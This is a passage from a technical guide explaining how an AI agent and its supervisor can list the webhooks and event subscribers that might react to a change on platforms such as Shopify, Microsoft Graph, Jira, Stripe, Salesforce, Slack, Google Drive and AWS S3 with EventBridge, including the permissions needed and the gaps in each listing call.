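Bitbucket also has its own event names. It calls a merge `pullrequest:fulfilled` and a push `repo:push`, so an agent that reuses its GitHub event names will find no matches and may conclude that the repository has no subscribers. Bitbucket splits long lists into pages, so the agent should follow the `next` link in each reply until a reply has none.

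The two webhook lists can also omit webhooks that belong to apps. An app installed on a Bitbucket workspace can declare webhooks in its own descriptor, as Connect apps do in Jira. A workspace administrator should therefore check the installed apps in the workspace's settings before treating the lists as complete.

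## Listing subscribers in business applications

An administrator can list most of the subscribers to a code repository. Online shops, office suites and other business applications often return far fewer, because many of their listing calls cover only the app that makes the call. An agent usually connects as an app, so if it has registered no webhooks, it may get an empty list even when other apps are subscribed to the same data. Some platforms offer administrators a wider list, but Google Drive has a kind of subscription that nobody can list.

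### Shopify: the calling app's own subscriptions

Shopify hosts online shops, and merchants install apps on them for tasks such as accounting and email marketing. If an agent cuts the prices of 500 products, a marketing app may email customers about a sale, and an accounting app may revalue the stock.

The agent can run the `webhookSubscriptions` query. According to Shopify's *Webhook Subscription Connection*, this query returns the subscriptions that the current app created through the API for the current shop. The agent is a different app from the other two, so it can't see their subscriptions. It would get the same empty reply however many other apps the shop had.

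The query also misses some of the agent's own subscriptions, because it returns only those created through the API, one shop at a time. It omits those written into the app's configuration file, `shopify.app.toml`, which apply to every shop that installs the app. In *Webhooks not getting registered*, a thread on Shopify's developer forum, a developer had put a subscription to `app/uninstalled` in the file, got an empty list from the query, and reported that the app wasn't registering its webhook subscriptions on installation. After another participant explained the difference, the developer confirmed that webhooks were arriving.

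The query is still useful when a company has built several tools into one Shopify app, because the agent's price change could trigger the company's own code. Each result includes the event type (which Shopify calls a topic), the destination and any filter. The destination can be a web address, a topic on Google's Pub/Sub messaging service or an Amazon EventBridge source, and the last two can pass events on to many more subscribers.

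The agent needs the merchant's help to find out about other companies' apps. The merchant can see which apps are installed on the shop, then check each app's settings or ask its developer what the app does when a price changes.

### Microsoft Graph: four answers to one call

Microsoft Graph is the API for Microsoft 365 data, such as Outlook mail, Teams chats and OneDrive files. An app lists subscriptions with `GET /subscriptions`, and the result depends on how the app signs in and for whom. An app using a delegated permission acts for a signed-in user, while one using an application permission acts as itself and doesn't need anyone to sign in.

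Suppose a company has five subscriptions to OneDrive files. The agent connects through an app called Filer, which has one subscription for Dana and one for Omar. A backup app also has one for each of them, and a contracts app has one for Omar. Microsoft documents four cases:

| How Filer makes the call | Permission it needs | Subscriptions in the reply | Number in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| For Dana, who has signed in | The delegated permission it used to create its subscriptions | Filer's, for Dana only | 1 |
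| As itself | The application permission it used to create its subscriptions | Filer's, for itself or any user | 2 |
| For Dana, who isn't an administrator | Delegated `Subscription.Read.All` | Every app's, for Dana only | 2 |
| For a Global Administrator | Delegated `Subscription.Read.All` | Every app's, for any user | 5 |

If the agent edits a file in Omar's OneDrive, three subscribers could react: Filer, the backup app and the contracts app. All three appear only in a Global Administrator's list, or in one made after Omar signs in and grants `Subscription.Read.All`. One person's sign-in isn't enough for a shared SharePoint list, because each colleague may have apps watching it.

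An agent that runs in the background as itself can list only its own app's subscriptions, even if an application permission gives it access to every user's files without anyone signing in. This is because Microsoft's permission table lists `Subscription.Read.All` only as a delegated permission. To get the full list, a Global Administrator has to sign in to an app that has this permission.

Global Administrator is the most powerful role in a Microsoft tenant, and few companies would want an agent to hold it while editing files. But a delegated app can do only what both the user's role and the app's permissions allow. A company could set up a separate app with `Subscription.Read.All` as its only Graph permission, have a Global Administrator sign in to it, and give the resulting list of subscriptions to the agent.

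Even the administrator's list may be incomplete. Microsoft describes it as covering subscriptions that any app created "for any user in the directory", while its description of the second case also includes subscriptions an app created for itself. An app needs an application permission to watch all Teams channel messages in an organization, and the table doesn't list `Subscription.Read.All` for that resource. The administrator's list might therefore omit an archiving tool that receives every channel message in the company. A supervisor could check by creating such a subscription in a test tenant and seeing whether the list includes it.

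Each entry identifies the app (`applicationId`), the user or app identity that created the subscription (`creatorId`), the watched resource, the types of change and the receiving address. The call doesn't accept the usual query parameters for filtering, so the agent has to download all the entries and search them itself. It should follow the links to further pages until there are none, even if a page is empty. It should also look for entries that watch broad resources. The sample entry in Microsoft's documentation watches `Users`, so a search for one employee's account would miss it.

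When an administrator deletes a user account or group, Microsoft first soft-deletes it, so it can still be restored, and sends an `updated` notification. It sends a `deleted` notification only after permanent deletion. An agent about to remove a former employee's account therefore needs to look for subscribers to `updated`.

Graph subscriptions also expire. The maximum lifetime is one hour for presence (whether someone is available or busy), three days for Teams chat messages, and 42,300 minutes (just over 29 days) for OneDrive files. Apps can renew their subscriptions before they expire, so an agent shouldn't rule out a subscriber just because its subscription expires soon. It should also repeat the query just before the change, since an earlier list may be out of date. After the change, OneDrive notifications usually go out in less than a minute but can take up to an hour.

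### Jira: two lists and the apps' own files

Jira keeps its webhooks in separate records. A call to `/rest/webhooks/1.0/webhook` returns what Atlassian calls admin webhooks, which people create in Jira's administration pages or through the same endpoint. A Jira administrator can read all of them. Each entry has a name, a description, a URL, a list of events, a search query and an enabled/disabled setting.

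An unfamiliar address in this list is worth checking even if the receiver only stores what it gets. Jira runs webhooks without applying any particular user's permissions, so a webhook can send out an issue that most employees aren't allowed to open. If an agent pastes a customer's bank details into a restricted issue, every matching webhook may send them outside Jira, unless the webhook's owner has excluded the message body.

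Apps register the second kind, dynamic webhooks, through `/rest/api/3/webhook`. Only Connect apps and OAuth 2.0 apps can list them, so an administrator can't do it with a personal login. Each app gets only the webhooks it registered itself.

An app can list Jira webhooks with the scopes `read:jira-work` and `manage:jira-webhook`, but these also let it create and delete webhooks. The narrower scopes `read:webhook:jira` and `read:jql:jira` are safer for an agent that only needs to list webhooks, because they don't let it create or delete them.

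For some apps, the call may return even fewer webhooks than documented. In *Jira Cloud api handles webhooks inconsistently (potential bug)*, a thread on Atlassian's developer forum, a developer reported that the call returned only the webhooks of the user who made it, not all of the app's. A reply called this a valid issue and linked to a ticket. Atlassian also limits an OAuth 2.0 app to five webhooks per user on each site, which is consistent with keeping each user's webhooks separate. An agent that acts for several people should repeat the call with each person's token unless it has confirmed that one call is enough.

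Dynamic webhooks expire 30 days after the app creates or last refreshes them. An expired webhook sends nothing, but it remains available for up to three months, during which the app can restore it. A past `expirationDate` therefore rules out a subscriber only until the app restores the webhook.

An agent that can't list other apps' dynamic webhooks can still rule them out for some changes. Apps can register these webhooks for only 20 event types, which cover issues, comments, issue properties, sprints and versions, but not projects, attachments or users. If the agent deletes a project, no dynamic webhook can receive the `project_deleted` event, although some may receive related events.

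An app can receive those other events through webhooks it declares in its Connect descriptor. Neither listing call is meant to return these webhooks. The administrator can see that the app is installed but has to get the descriptor, or an explanation of it, from the app's developer.

Atlassian is phasing out this third kind. Its *Getting ready for Connect end of support* sets January 31, 2027 as the end of support for Connect, a month later than planned. Developers are moving their apps to Forge, a newer Atlassian framework, and more than 95% of paid app seats had moved when Atlassian announced the new date. The conversion tool turns the descriptor, `atlassian-connect.json`, into a Forge manifest, `manifest.yml`, so for most paid apps the manifest is the file to request from the developer.

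Atlassian will end support for Connect on January 31 but won't shut it down then, so an agent should still count a Connect app as a possible subscriber in February. After support ends, Atlassian will fix only critical security problems in Connect, and some apps may stop working without notice. Jira's "Connected apps" page marks Connect apps with a warning, unless the developer has replaced the warning with a link to a migration plan.

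### Stripe: one account's list, and the platform above it

Stripe, a payment processor, lets a business list all the webhooks on its own account, so Stripe's list covers much more than Shopify's. It mainly leaves out subscriptions that belong to other accounts.

Stripe has two listing calls, and the older one, `GET /v1/webhook_endpoints`, returns only webhooks. According to Stripe's *List all webhook endpoints*, this call returns 10 entries per page by default and up to 100 on request. An account can have 16 destinations, so a script that reads only the first page at the default size can miss six.

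The newer call is `GET /v2/core/event_destinations`. An event destination is a webhook, an Amazon EventBridge bus or a destination on Azure Event Grid, so this call can return subscribers that the older one can't. Stripe's *List Event Destinations* notes that Stripe leaves out webhook addresses unless the caller requests them with the `include` parameter. An agent that omits the parameter gets `null` for the address and could mistake a working webhook for a broken one. Making both calls and combining the results is safest.

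Both lists include each destination's event types. Stripe's *Webhook Endpoints* explains that an asterisk in the older list means every event except those that a developer has to select explicitly. The agent should check for more than one type, because one action can cause several events. Stripe's *How events work* says that creating a customer's subscription (a recurring payment) can generate `customer.subscription.created`, `invoice.created`, `invoice.paid` and `charge.created`. A warehouse system that listens only for `invoice.paid` might then send out a parcel.

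Stripe also lets one business manage payments for others. A marketplace for handmade goods, for example, can be a "platform", with each seller as a "connected account". The marketplace can create a webhook that receives events from all its sellers. If an agent working for one seller refunds an order, the webhook may notify the marketplace, which may then close the order and email the buyer. The webhook belongs to the marketplace's account, so it shouldn't appear in the seller's list of webhooks, and the agent has to ask the marketplace about it.

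An agent working for the marketplace has the opposite problem. It can see the webhook but needs to know whose events it covers. The newer list shows this in a field called `events_from`. Stripe's *Updates the events_from parameter on event destinations to accept string values* (2026) defines four values:

- `@self` covers the account that owns the destination.
- `@accounts` covers the accounts connected to that platform.
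- `@organization_members` covers the accounts in the owner's organization.
- `@organization_members/@accounts` covers accounts connected to any platform in the organization.

Before this change, the first two values were `self` and `other_accounts`. A script that still searches for the old names in replies from the new version will find no matches. The older list is less helpful here because the documented webhook entry has no field showing whether the webhook covers connected accounts.

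A change made in test mode can still reach a live webhook. According to Stripe's *Connect account webhook configurations*, if a seller's account is connected to the platform only in live mode, the platform's live webhook receives the seller's test events as well as live ones. Test events have a `livemode` field set to false, but a platform that doesn't check the field could treat a test refund as real.

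One destination can also stand for many subscribers. Stripe's *Send events to Amazon EventBridge* explains that a bus can route Stripe's events to 20 supported targets, but Stripe's list doesn't show those targets. Subscribers can react late because Stripe retries delivery of a live event for up to three days. If the warehouse system is down on Friday, it may not process the agent's change until Sunday.

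### Salesforce: automations inside the platform

Salesforce, which stores companies' customer records, can publish an event when a record changes (change data capture). Companies can also define their own event types, called platform events. An agent can list the subscribers to either kind by querying the `EventBusSubscriber` object. Before editing customer accounts, it can filter the `Topic` field for `AccountChangeEvent`.

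The result covers triggers (code that runs inside Salesforce), as well as processes and flows (automations that people build without writing code). Salesforce's *EventBusSubscriber* states that the object leaves out subscribers that connect through CometD or the Pub/Sub API. These are the two ways an outside program can keep a connection open and receive events as they happen, so the list omits the data warehouse, the billing system and any other outside subscriber.

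Salesforce's *Platform Events Developer Guide* confirms that neither the user interface nor the API exposes these subscribers, so a login with more permissions doesn't help. The company has to search its own systems for programs that log in to Salesforce and listen for events. Only internal users of the Salesforce organization can query the object, so an agent that signs in as an outside partner or customer can't use it.

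The list also omits some automations inside Salesforce. It includes those that subscribe to events, but not flows that start directly when somebody saves a record.

A subscriber whose `Status` is `Running` is receiving events, while `Suspended` and `Error` mean that Salesforce has disconnected it. Modifying a suspended subscriber can automatically resume its subscription, starting with new events. An agent that corrects a typo in a suspended trigger could therefore switch it back on, and the agent's next edit to a customer account might run code that an administrator had stopped.

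A single entry can also represent several subscribers. If the `Name` field contains "Process", at least one paused flow is waiting for the event, but the entry doesn't show how many. Searching the organization's configuration files won't find these flows, because the Metadata API, which retrieves those files, doesn't return paused flows as subscribers.

### Slack: settings that belong to each app

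Slack doesn't keep a shared list of event subscriptions for a workspace, which is a company's area in the chat service. Slack's *The Events API* describes how each app's developer turns on subscriptions in that app's settings and chooses the events. Before deleting old files from a channel, an agent would have to check every app separately to find out which ones subscribe to `file_deleted`.

The settings are easy to get for an app the company built itself, because they are in the app's manifest, a file that describes its configuration. Whoever manages the app can copy the manifest from the settings pages or fetch it with `apps.manifest.export`, according to Slack's *Configuring apps with app manifests*. The call exports one app's manifest at a time and returns an error for apps that aren't eligible. The settings for another company's app are harder to get because its developer controls them.

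In the manifest, the agent should look for `event_subscriptions`, which lists the events and often a `request_url`, the address that receives them. Some apps have no address because they use Socket Mode, receiving events through a connection they open to Slack. Slack's *Export an app manifest from an existing app* contains a sample with one event, no address and `socket_mode_enabled` set to true. A script that looks only for addresses would miss this app.

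Slack also has a call named `apps.event.authorizations.list`, which returns the places where the calling app is installed and can see a given event. It does not list the other apps subscribed to that event, although its name may suggest that.

A workspace administrator can use permissions to narrow the search. An app needs the `files:read` scope to subscribe to file events, so the administrator can ignore apps without it when an agent deletes files. An app also receives only events that the people who authorized it can see. For a private channel with four members, that leaves the apps those four people authorized and any bots in the channel. Some of these apps may not subscribe to anything, but the administrator has only a handful to ask about instead of every app in the workspace.

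### Google Drive: channels that nobody can list

Google Drive's older kind of subscription is the notification channel. An app creates one with a "watch" request for a single file or for all the changes a user can see, and Google sends an HTTP request to the app's address when something changes. Google's *REST Resource*, the reference for channels, contains only the method `stop` and has no method for listing channels.

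This also applies to the app that created the channel. When Google accepts a watch request, its reply includes the channel's ID, the ID of the watched resource and usually an expiry time, and the app has to save these. If it loses them, it can recover both IDs from the headers of the next notification. A company can also search its server logs for the same headers to find channels that send notifications to its own servers, but this won't find channels that send them elsewhere.

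The file's sharing settings help show who could be watching it. Google's *Notifications for resource changes* explains that a watch request works only if the user or service account making it has access to the resource. A service account is an account for a program instead of a person. If a spreadsheet is shared with three people and one service account, the agent's supervisor can ask about the apps those four accounts use. If anyone with the link can open the file, the sharing settings hardly narrow down who could be watching.

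A supervisor who finds an unwanted channel may be unable to turn it off. If a person's account created the channel, only that person can stop it, using the same app. Channels can expire, and Google doesn't renew them automatically. If an app creates a replacement before the old channel expires, the two may overlap, and one edit can notify the app twice.

Apps can also subscribe to Drive through the newer Google Workspace Events API, which does have a listing call, `subscriptions.list()`. When an app calls it for a signed-in user, Google returns only the subscriptions that this user authorized this app to create. Only Google Chat apps can call it as themselves and get all their own subscriptions. An agent that works with Drive files therefore has to make the call separately for each user, and neither method returns other apps' subscriptions.

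The call requires the agent to name at least one event type. Google has separate types for trashing a file and deleting it, so an agent that plans to do both should ask for both. The agent can also restrict the search to one file, but it probably shouldn't, because the search would then miss any subscription that covers the file through its folder or shared drive.

Changing who can open a file can stop a subscriber from receiving events about it, because a subscription receives events only for files that the person who authorized it can access. If a former project manager authorized the team's backup tool and an agent removes that manager from a folder, the tool stops getting events about the folder. Google leaves the subscription active, so a later check of the subscription list would not reveal the problem.

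### Why platforms keep apps apart

Platforms rarely explain why they hide one app's subscriptions from another, but the details of their lists suggest several reasons.

Microsoft, Stripe and Atlassian leave secrets out of their listings. Microsoft omits `clientState` from its replies "for security purposes". The app chooses this value, and Microsoft repeats it in every notification so that the receiver can check where the message came from. Anyone who knew both the receiver's address and this value could send fake notifications that pass the check. Stripe returns a webhook's signing secret only when the webhook is created, and Atlassian never shows a saved secret again.

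The existence of a subscription can be sensitive even without the secret. A marketing app that could list a shop's subscriptions would learn which competing apps the merchant also uses. A merchant who allows an app to change prices hasn't agreed to share that information. Similarly, a subscription to an employee's calendar in a company's Microsoft tenant might reveal that the employee uses a scheduling service for job interviews.

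Separation also keeps apps from deleting each other's webhooks. When an app asks Jira to delete a list of dynamic webhooks, Jira ignores any IDs that belong to another app, so a faulty clean-up script can remove only its own app's webhooks.

These are good reasons to keep one app from reading everything about another, but weaker ones for hiding the whole list from an administrator, who decides which apps the company uses. Microsoft gives a Global Administrator a list of every app's subscriptions without the secret values, and Stripe shows an account's webhooks with their addresses hidden by default. Shopify and Slack could in principle offer something similar, perhaps with only the name of each app and the events it receives. An administrator would still learn something about colleagues' private choices from such a list, but administrators of office software can often see this kind of information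 already.

Because of this separation, an agent assessing a change can't tell whether an empty list from Shopify or from Jira's dynamic webhook call means that there are no subscribers or only that the agent itself has none. The agent's supervisor has to check for other subscribers by hand. If a shop has 12 apps that can read product data, somebody has to check up to 12 sets of settings before a large price change, and some of the apps' makers may take days to answer questions. The alternative is to give the agent more access, as with Microsoft's Global Administrator sign-in, but that creates a risk of its own.

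When nobody can supply the subscriber list, the agent can treat every installed app with permission to receive the event as a possible subscriber. This will overstate the number of reactions, but it is safer than treating an empty list as complete.

The calls and their main gaps compare as follows:

| Platform | Call or place to look | Whose subscriptions appear | Who can look | Known omissions |
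|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopify | `webhookSubscriptions` query | The calling app's, for one shop | The app, with its access to the shop | Other apps; the app's own subscriptions in `shopify.app.toml` |
| Microsoft Graph, ordinary app | `GET /subscriptions` | The calling app's, for one user or for all | The app, with the permission it used to subscribe | Other apps |
| Microsoft Graph, any user with `Subscription.Read.All` | The same call | Every app's, for the signed-in user | An app with the delegated permission | Other users |
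| Microsoft Graph, Global Administrator | The same call | Every app's, for all users | An app with delegated `Subscription.Read.All` and the administrator's sign-in | Possibly subscriptions that apps created for themselves |
| Jira admin webhooks | `GET /rest/webhooks/1.0/webhook` | The whole site's | A Jira administrator | Dynamic webhooks; webhooks in descriptors |
| Jira dynamic webhooks | `GET /rest/api/3/webhook` | The calling app's, possibly only for one user | A Connect or OAuth 2.0 app with the right scopes | Other apps; admin webhooks; webhooks in descriptors |
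| Jira descriptor webhooks | The app's descriptor | One app's | The app's developer | Everything the app registers through the API |
| Stripe | `GET /v1/webhook_endpoints` and `GET /v2/core/event_destinations` | The account's own | Someone with the account's secret key | Webhooks of a platform the account is connected to; targets behind an event bus |
| Salesforce | `EventBusSubscriber` query | Triggers, processes and flows in the organization | An internal user | Outside programs using CometD or the Pub/Sub API; flows that start when somebody saves a record |
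| Slack | `apps.manifest.export`, or the app's settings | One app's | Whoever manages the app | Every other app |
| Google Drive channels | None | None | Nobody | All channels |
| Google Workspace Events API | `subscriptions.list()` | The calling app's, for one user | An app with a scope for the event type | Other apps; other users; Drive channels |

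## Listing subscribers of a storage bucket: S3, EventBridge and other clouds

Amazon S3 is the file storage service of Amazon Web Services (AWS). In S3, a file is called an object, its container is called a bucket, and its full name, such as `archive/2019/invoice-0001.pdf`, is called its key. Companies often set up automatic actions that run when objects in a bucket change, so deleting an object may remove a search entry, send an email or start a billing job.

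An agent with the right permission can read every subscription stored on a bucket, whoever created it. Few of the business applications allow that. The harder part is EventBridge, the AWS event bus. The bucket's settings show whether events go to the bus but not who receives them there, so the agent has to search the bus as well. The steps are:

1. Read the bucket's notification configuration.
2. Look up who reads from each topic or queue in it.
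3. List the rules on the event bus, in the bucket's Region.
4. Test a sample event against each rule's pattern, and list the targets of the rules that match.
5. Check for rules that react to AWS's log of API calls, which the bucket's settings don't show.

### The bucket's notification configuration

The agent starts by calling `GetBucketNotificationConfiguration`. By default, only the bucket's owner can make this call, according to AWS's *GetBucketNotificationConfiguration*, but the owner can grant others the `s3:GetBucketNotification` permission. The permission's name omits "Configuration", which is easy to get wrong when writing an access policy. The agent can also include the ID of the account it expects to own the bucket. If another account owns it, the call fails with a 403 error, so the agent doesn't mistake another account's similarly named bucket for the right one.

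The reply has up to four parts:

| Part of the reply | Where the events go | What the agent still has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| `LambdaFunctionConfigurations` | A Lambda function, code that AWS runs on demand | What the code does |
| `TopicConfigurations` | An SNS topic, which copies each message to its subscribers | Who subscribes to the topic |
| `QueueConfigurations` | An SQS queue, which stores messages until a program collects them | Which programs read the queue |
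| `EventBridgeConfiguration` | The event bus | Which rules match, and their targets |

AWS's command-line tool prints these names, as AWS's *get-bucket-notification-configuration* shows. The raw API reply lists a Lambda function under `CloudFunctionConfiguration`, so a script that searches the reply for the command-line name will find no functions.

Each Lambda, SNS or SQS entry contains a list of event types and one destination, identified by its ARN (Amazon Resource Name), which normally includes the Region and account. An entry may also have a filter, which can test only the start (prefix) or end (suffix) of the object's key. An entry without a filter covers every object in the bucket.

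AWS's *Event notification types and destinations* lists the event types. Some end in an asterisk, such as `s3:ObjectRemoved:*`, which covers every kind of removal by an API call. Some everyday changes trigger different events than their names suggest:

- Uploading a new file over an old one triggers `s3:ObjectCreated:Put` and no removal event.
- Moving an object in an ordinary bucket means copying it and deleting the original. The copy triggers `s3:ObjectCreated:Copy` under the new key, and the deletion triggers a removal event under the old one. A prefix filter may match only one of them.
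- Setting an object's access list to what it already was triggers nothing.

Unlike the other notification settings, `EventBridgeConfiguration` has no fields. If it is present, the bucket sends events to EventBridge. Python and some other languages treat an empty object as false in a condition, so a script that tests the object's value would treat an enabled setting as disabled. The agent should test whether `EventBridgeConfiguration` exists in the response.

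Once EventBridge is turned on for a bucket, S3 sends it every event type in a fixed list, according to AWS's *Using EventBridge*, so the bucket's owner can't choose among them. The list covers creating, deleting and restoring objects, and changing their tags, access lists and storage classes. It doesn't include replication or annotations (extra information attached to an object), so the agent can look for subscribers to those in the other three parts.

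If the whole reply is empty, the bucket has no notifications set up, but a rule on the event bus may still react to changes recorded in the log of API calls.

### From a topic or queue to its readers

For an SNS topic, the agent calls `ListSubscriptionsByTopic` with the ARN from the bucket's configuration. Each entry includes a protocol (such as email, HTTPS or Lambda), the receiving address and the account that owns the subscription. Each page of results holds up to 100 subscriptions. The topic must be in the same Region as the bucket, so the agent doesn't need to search other Regions.

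If an entry has `PendingConfirmation` instead of an ARN, the recipient hasn't confirmed the subscription and doesn't receive messages yet. A confirmed subscription can have its own filter, which the list doesn't include. The agent can get the filter by calling `GetSubscriptionAttributes` for each subscription. Until it has checked the filters, it should assume that messages reach every confirmed subscription.

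SQS has no list of a queue's readers, because programs collect the messages by polling. The agent can find any Lambda functions that read from the queue by calling Lambda's `ListEventSourceMappings` with the queue's ARN. To find other programs, it has to ask the queue's owner.

### Buses, rules and targets

If the EventBridge switch is on, S3 sends the bucket's events to the account's default event bus in the bucket's Region. Each EventBridge rule belongs to one Region, so if the agent's tools are set to Ireland and the bucket is in Frankfurt, the agent will list the wrong rules and get no error message. `GetBucketLocation` returns the bucket's Region, or an empty value if the bucket is in Northern Virginia (`us-east-1`).

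The agent then calls `ListEventBuses`. According to AWS's *ListEventBuses*, the reply covers the default bus, custom buses and partner buses, which receive events from outside software companies. The reply includes each bus's access policy but not its subscribers.

AWS services send their events to EventBridge's default bus, so a rule on a custom bus won't receive S3 events, even if its pattern matches, unless a rule on the default bus forwards them. This is why a developer received no events in *Created Eventbridge + Lambda for S3 events, but the events are missing*, a thread on AWS's question-and-answer site, after turning on EventBridge for a bucket and writing a rule for new objects on a custom bus. The agent should start with the default bus and look for targets that are themselves buses.

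`ListRules` returns the rules on one bus. If the agent leaves out the bus name, it gets the rules on the default bus, according to AWS's *ListRules*. The default bus is usually the right place to start, but a script that loops over five buses without passing their names will return the default bus's rules five times.

Each page holds at most 100 rules, and the reply includes a token if there are more. AWS's command-line tool fetches the remaining pages automatically unless someone has turned this off, but an agent that calls the API directly has to request each page itself.

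Each rule in the reply can include these fields:

- `EventPattern`, the filter
- `State`, which shows whether the rule is on
- `ScheduleExpression`, if the rule runs at set times
- `ManagedBy`, if an AWS service created the rule for the customer

A rule with a schedule and no pattern runs on a timer, so the agent's change can't trigger it. If a rule seems to have neither, the agent probably can't read its pattern. AWS's *Amazon EventBridge extends Customer Managed Key support to rule filter patterns* (2025) announced that customers can encrypt patterns with their own keys, so an agent may need access to the key as well as the rule. If the agent can't read a rule's pattern, it should assume the rule matches.

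The reply doesn't include targets, so the agent has to call `ListTargetsByRule` once for each matching rule. According to AWS's *ListTargetsByRule*, this call also uses the default bus if the agent omits the bus name. Omitting it can do more damage here, because the default bus and a custom bus can each have a rule called `cleanup`. An agent that wants the targets of the custom bus's rule would then get those of the default bus's rule.

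The entry for a target that runs a database query can include the query's text, so the agent may be able to read exactly what will happen. If the target is a web address, its entry contains the ARN of an "API destination", and the agent needs `DescribeApiDestination` to find the URL. An ARN also shows whether a target is in another account. According to the AWS Compute Blog, this is possible for every type of target that EventBridge supports.

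AWS's *What Is Amazon EventBridge?* recommends that new applications use the enhanced type of custom bus, which has subscribers instead of rules, so agents will probably encounter this type more often. Management calls for enhanced buses go through a separate endpoint, `eventsv2`. These buses keep events for a set period and can replay them, so a subscriber might process a deletion event again long after the agent has finished.

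### Testing a sample event against each pattern

EventBridge has no listing call that returns every rule that reacts to a given bucket. `ListRules` can filter only by bus and by the beginning of a rule's name. AWS's *ListRuleNamesByTarget* describes `ListRuleNamesByTarget` as finding the rules that can invoke a given target, which is useful if the agent already suspects a particular function. Despite its name, `ListEventSources` lists outside companies' connections to EventBridge.

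The agent therefore has to check every rule's pattern. It can read simple patterns directly, but number ranges, exclusions and alternatives are easy to misread. `TestEventPattern` takes a pattern and a sample event, compares them using EventBridge's own matching logic, and returns true or false.

For the deletion of an old invoice, the sample could look like this:

```json
{
  "id": "00000000-0000-0000-0000-000000000001",
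  "account": "111122223333",
  "source": "aws.s3",
  "time": "2026-12-05T10:00:00Z",
  "region": "eu-central-1",
  "resources": ["arn:aws:s3:::acme-records"],
  "detail-type": "Object Deleted",
  "detail": {
    "bucket": {"name": "acme-records"},
    "object": {"key": "archive/2019/invoice-0001.pdf"},
    "reason": "DeleteObject",
    "deletion-type": "Delete Marker Created"
  }
}
```

AWS's *TestEventPattern* lists the seven fields before `detail` as mandatory. An agent that leaves out `detail` would still get an answer, but often a wrong one. A pattern that tests the bucket's name would return false because the sample contains no name, and the agent would rule out a real subscriber. The sample above could cause the same error because it lacks some fields found in real events, such as who made the request. The safest approach is to copy a real event from the same bucket and change the key.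 ARNs also need care because EventBridge treats a colon and a slash as different characters, while most AWS services treat them as the same.

One sample key can't represent every object in a large change. If a pattern selects keys that begin with `archive/2021/`, testing it with a key from 2019 returns false even though the agent is about to delete objects from both years. The agent can collect the prefixes and suffixes in the patterns and test one key for each.

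The test also ignores whether a rule is enabled, since the agent supplies only the pattern. It returns true for a disabled rule with a matching pattern, so the agent has to check `State` separately. A supervisor can test a pattern by hand in AWS's web console, as AWS's *Testing event patterns using the EventBridge Sandbox* describes.

### Configuration changes and the log of API calls

S3's own events are about objects. If an agent changes the bucket itself, for example by editing its access policy or deleting it, S3 doesn't send EventBridge an event directly. Subscribers can still find out through CloudTrail, an AWS service that records API calls and passes them to the default event bus. This works whether or not EventBridge notifications are turned on for the bucket.

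These events differ from the earlier sample. AWS's *Amazon Simple Storage Service events* gives their type as `AWS API Call via CloudTrail`, with the name of the call in the `eventName` field. To find out which subscribers will react to a new access policy, the agent has to test a sample event of this type with `eventName` set to `PutBucketPolicy`.

CloudTrail events reach rules only if the customer has a trail, a setting that specifies what CloudTrail records, with logging switched on. Delivery also depends on the rule's state. AWS distinguishes management events, which concern a resource's settings, from data events, which concern its contents. Management events can be changes ("write") or lookups ("read-only").

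| Rule state | Configuration changes | Lookups | Calls on objects, if the trail records them |
|---|---|---|---|
| `DISABLED` | No | No | No |
| `ENABLED` | Yes | No | Yes |
| `ENABLED_WITH_ALL_CLOUDTRAIL_MANAGEMENT_EVENTS` | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An agent about to change a bucket's settings should therefore count matching rules in either enabled state. The older *list_rules* reference for Botocore, a library that many Python programs use to call AWS, could mislead the agent because it describes `ENABLED` as excluding all management events delivered through CloudTrail. According to AWS's current guide, `ENABLED` excludes only the read-only ones.

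An EventBridge rule in the `ENABLED_WITH_ALL_CLOUDTRAIL_MANAGEMENT_EVENTS` state can match read-only management events. These include lookups such as `ListRules`, and AWS also gives `TestEventPattern` as an example. If a security team has a rule in this state with a broad pattern, the agent's search for subscribers could set off an alert before the agent has changed anything.

Subscribers can also learn about deleted objects through CloudTrail. AWS re:Post's *eventbridge rule monitors s3* contains a sample rule that reacts to `PutObject`, `DeleteObject` and `DeleteObjects` calls under two prefixes. The rule works only if a trail records data events for the bucket. AWS's *Logging data events* explains that whatever a trail logs becomes available in EventBridge. A bucket with an empty notification configuration can therefore still have a subscriber that reacts to deletions.

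A rule whose pattern is just `{"source": ["aws.s3"]}` matches events from both routes, so one deletion may notify the rule's target twice. AWS describes the delivery of S3's direct events as durable, but AWS services send events to CloudTrail only on a best-effort basis, so a subscriber that depends on CloudTrail may miss some.

If the agent uses a different account from the bucket owner's, it should also check the rules in its own account. According to AWS's *Amazon S3 CloudTrail events*, CloudTrail delivers records of object-level calls to the account that made them, except for some refused requests.

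### Permissions for each call

AWS controls access through IAM (Identity and Access Management), where each permission consists of a service's name and an action. Most permissions the search needs have the same name as the call they allow, but two of the S3 permissions don't.

| Call | IAM permission | What the agent learns |
|---|---|---|
| `GetBucketLocation` | `s3:GetBucketLocation` | The Region to search |
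| `GetBucketVersioning` | `s3:GetBucketVersioning` | Whether S3 keeps old versions |
| `ListObjectVersions` | `s3:ListBucketVersions` | How many versions a deletion will remove |
| `GetBucketNotificationConfiguration` | `s3:GetBucketNotification` | Functions, topics, queues and the EventBridge switch |
| `ListSubscriptionsByTopic` | `sns:ListSubscriptionsByTopic` | A topic's subscribers |
| `GetSubscriptionAttributes` | `sns:GetSubscriptionAttributes` | One subscription's filter |
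| `ListEventSourceMappings` | `lambda:ListEventSourceMappings` | Functions that read a queue |
| `ListEventBuses` | `events:ListEventBuses` | Buses in one Region |
| `ListRules` | `events:ListRules` | Rules, patterns and states on one bus |
| `TestEventPattern` | `events:TestEventPattern` | Whether a sample event matches |
| `ListTargetsByRule` | `events:ListTargetsByRule` | One rule's targets |
| `ListRuleNamesByTarget` | `events:ListRuleNamesByTarget` | Rules that can call a known target |
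| `DescribeApiDestination` | `events:DescribeApiDestination` | The URL behind a web target |
| `DescribeTrails` | `cloudtrail:DescribeTrails` | Which trails exist |
| `GetTrailStatus` | `cloudtrail:GetTrailStatus` | Whether a trail is logging |
| `GetEventSelectors` | `cloudtrail:GetEventSelectors` | Whether a trail records calls on objects |

None of these permissions lets the agent change a setting. It doesn't need `s3:PutBucketNotification`, which would let it overwrite the bucket's whole notification configuration.

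### Deleting 40,000 objects

Suppose a supervisor asks an agent to delete 40,000 objects under `archive/` in the bucket `acme-records`. The bucket is versioned, which means that S3 keeps old versions of its objects. The agent could delete the objects in two ways:

- If it gives only the keys, S3 keeps the data and adds a delete marker to each object. The marker hides the object, and anyone with the right permission can bring the object back by removing the marker.
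- If it gives each object's version ID along with the key, S3 permanently deletes that version.

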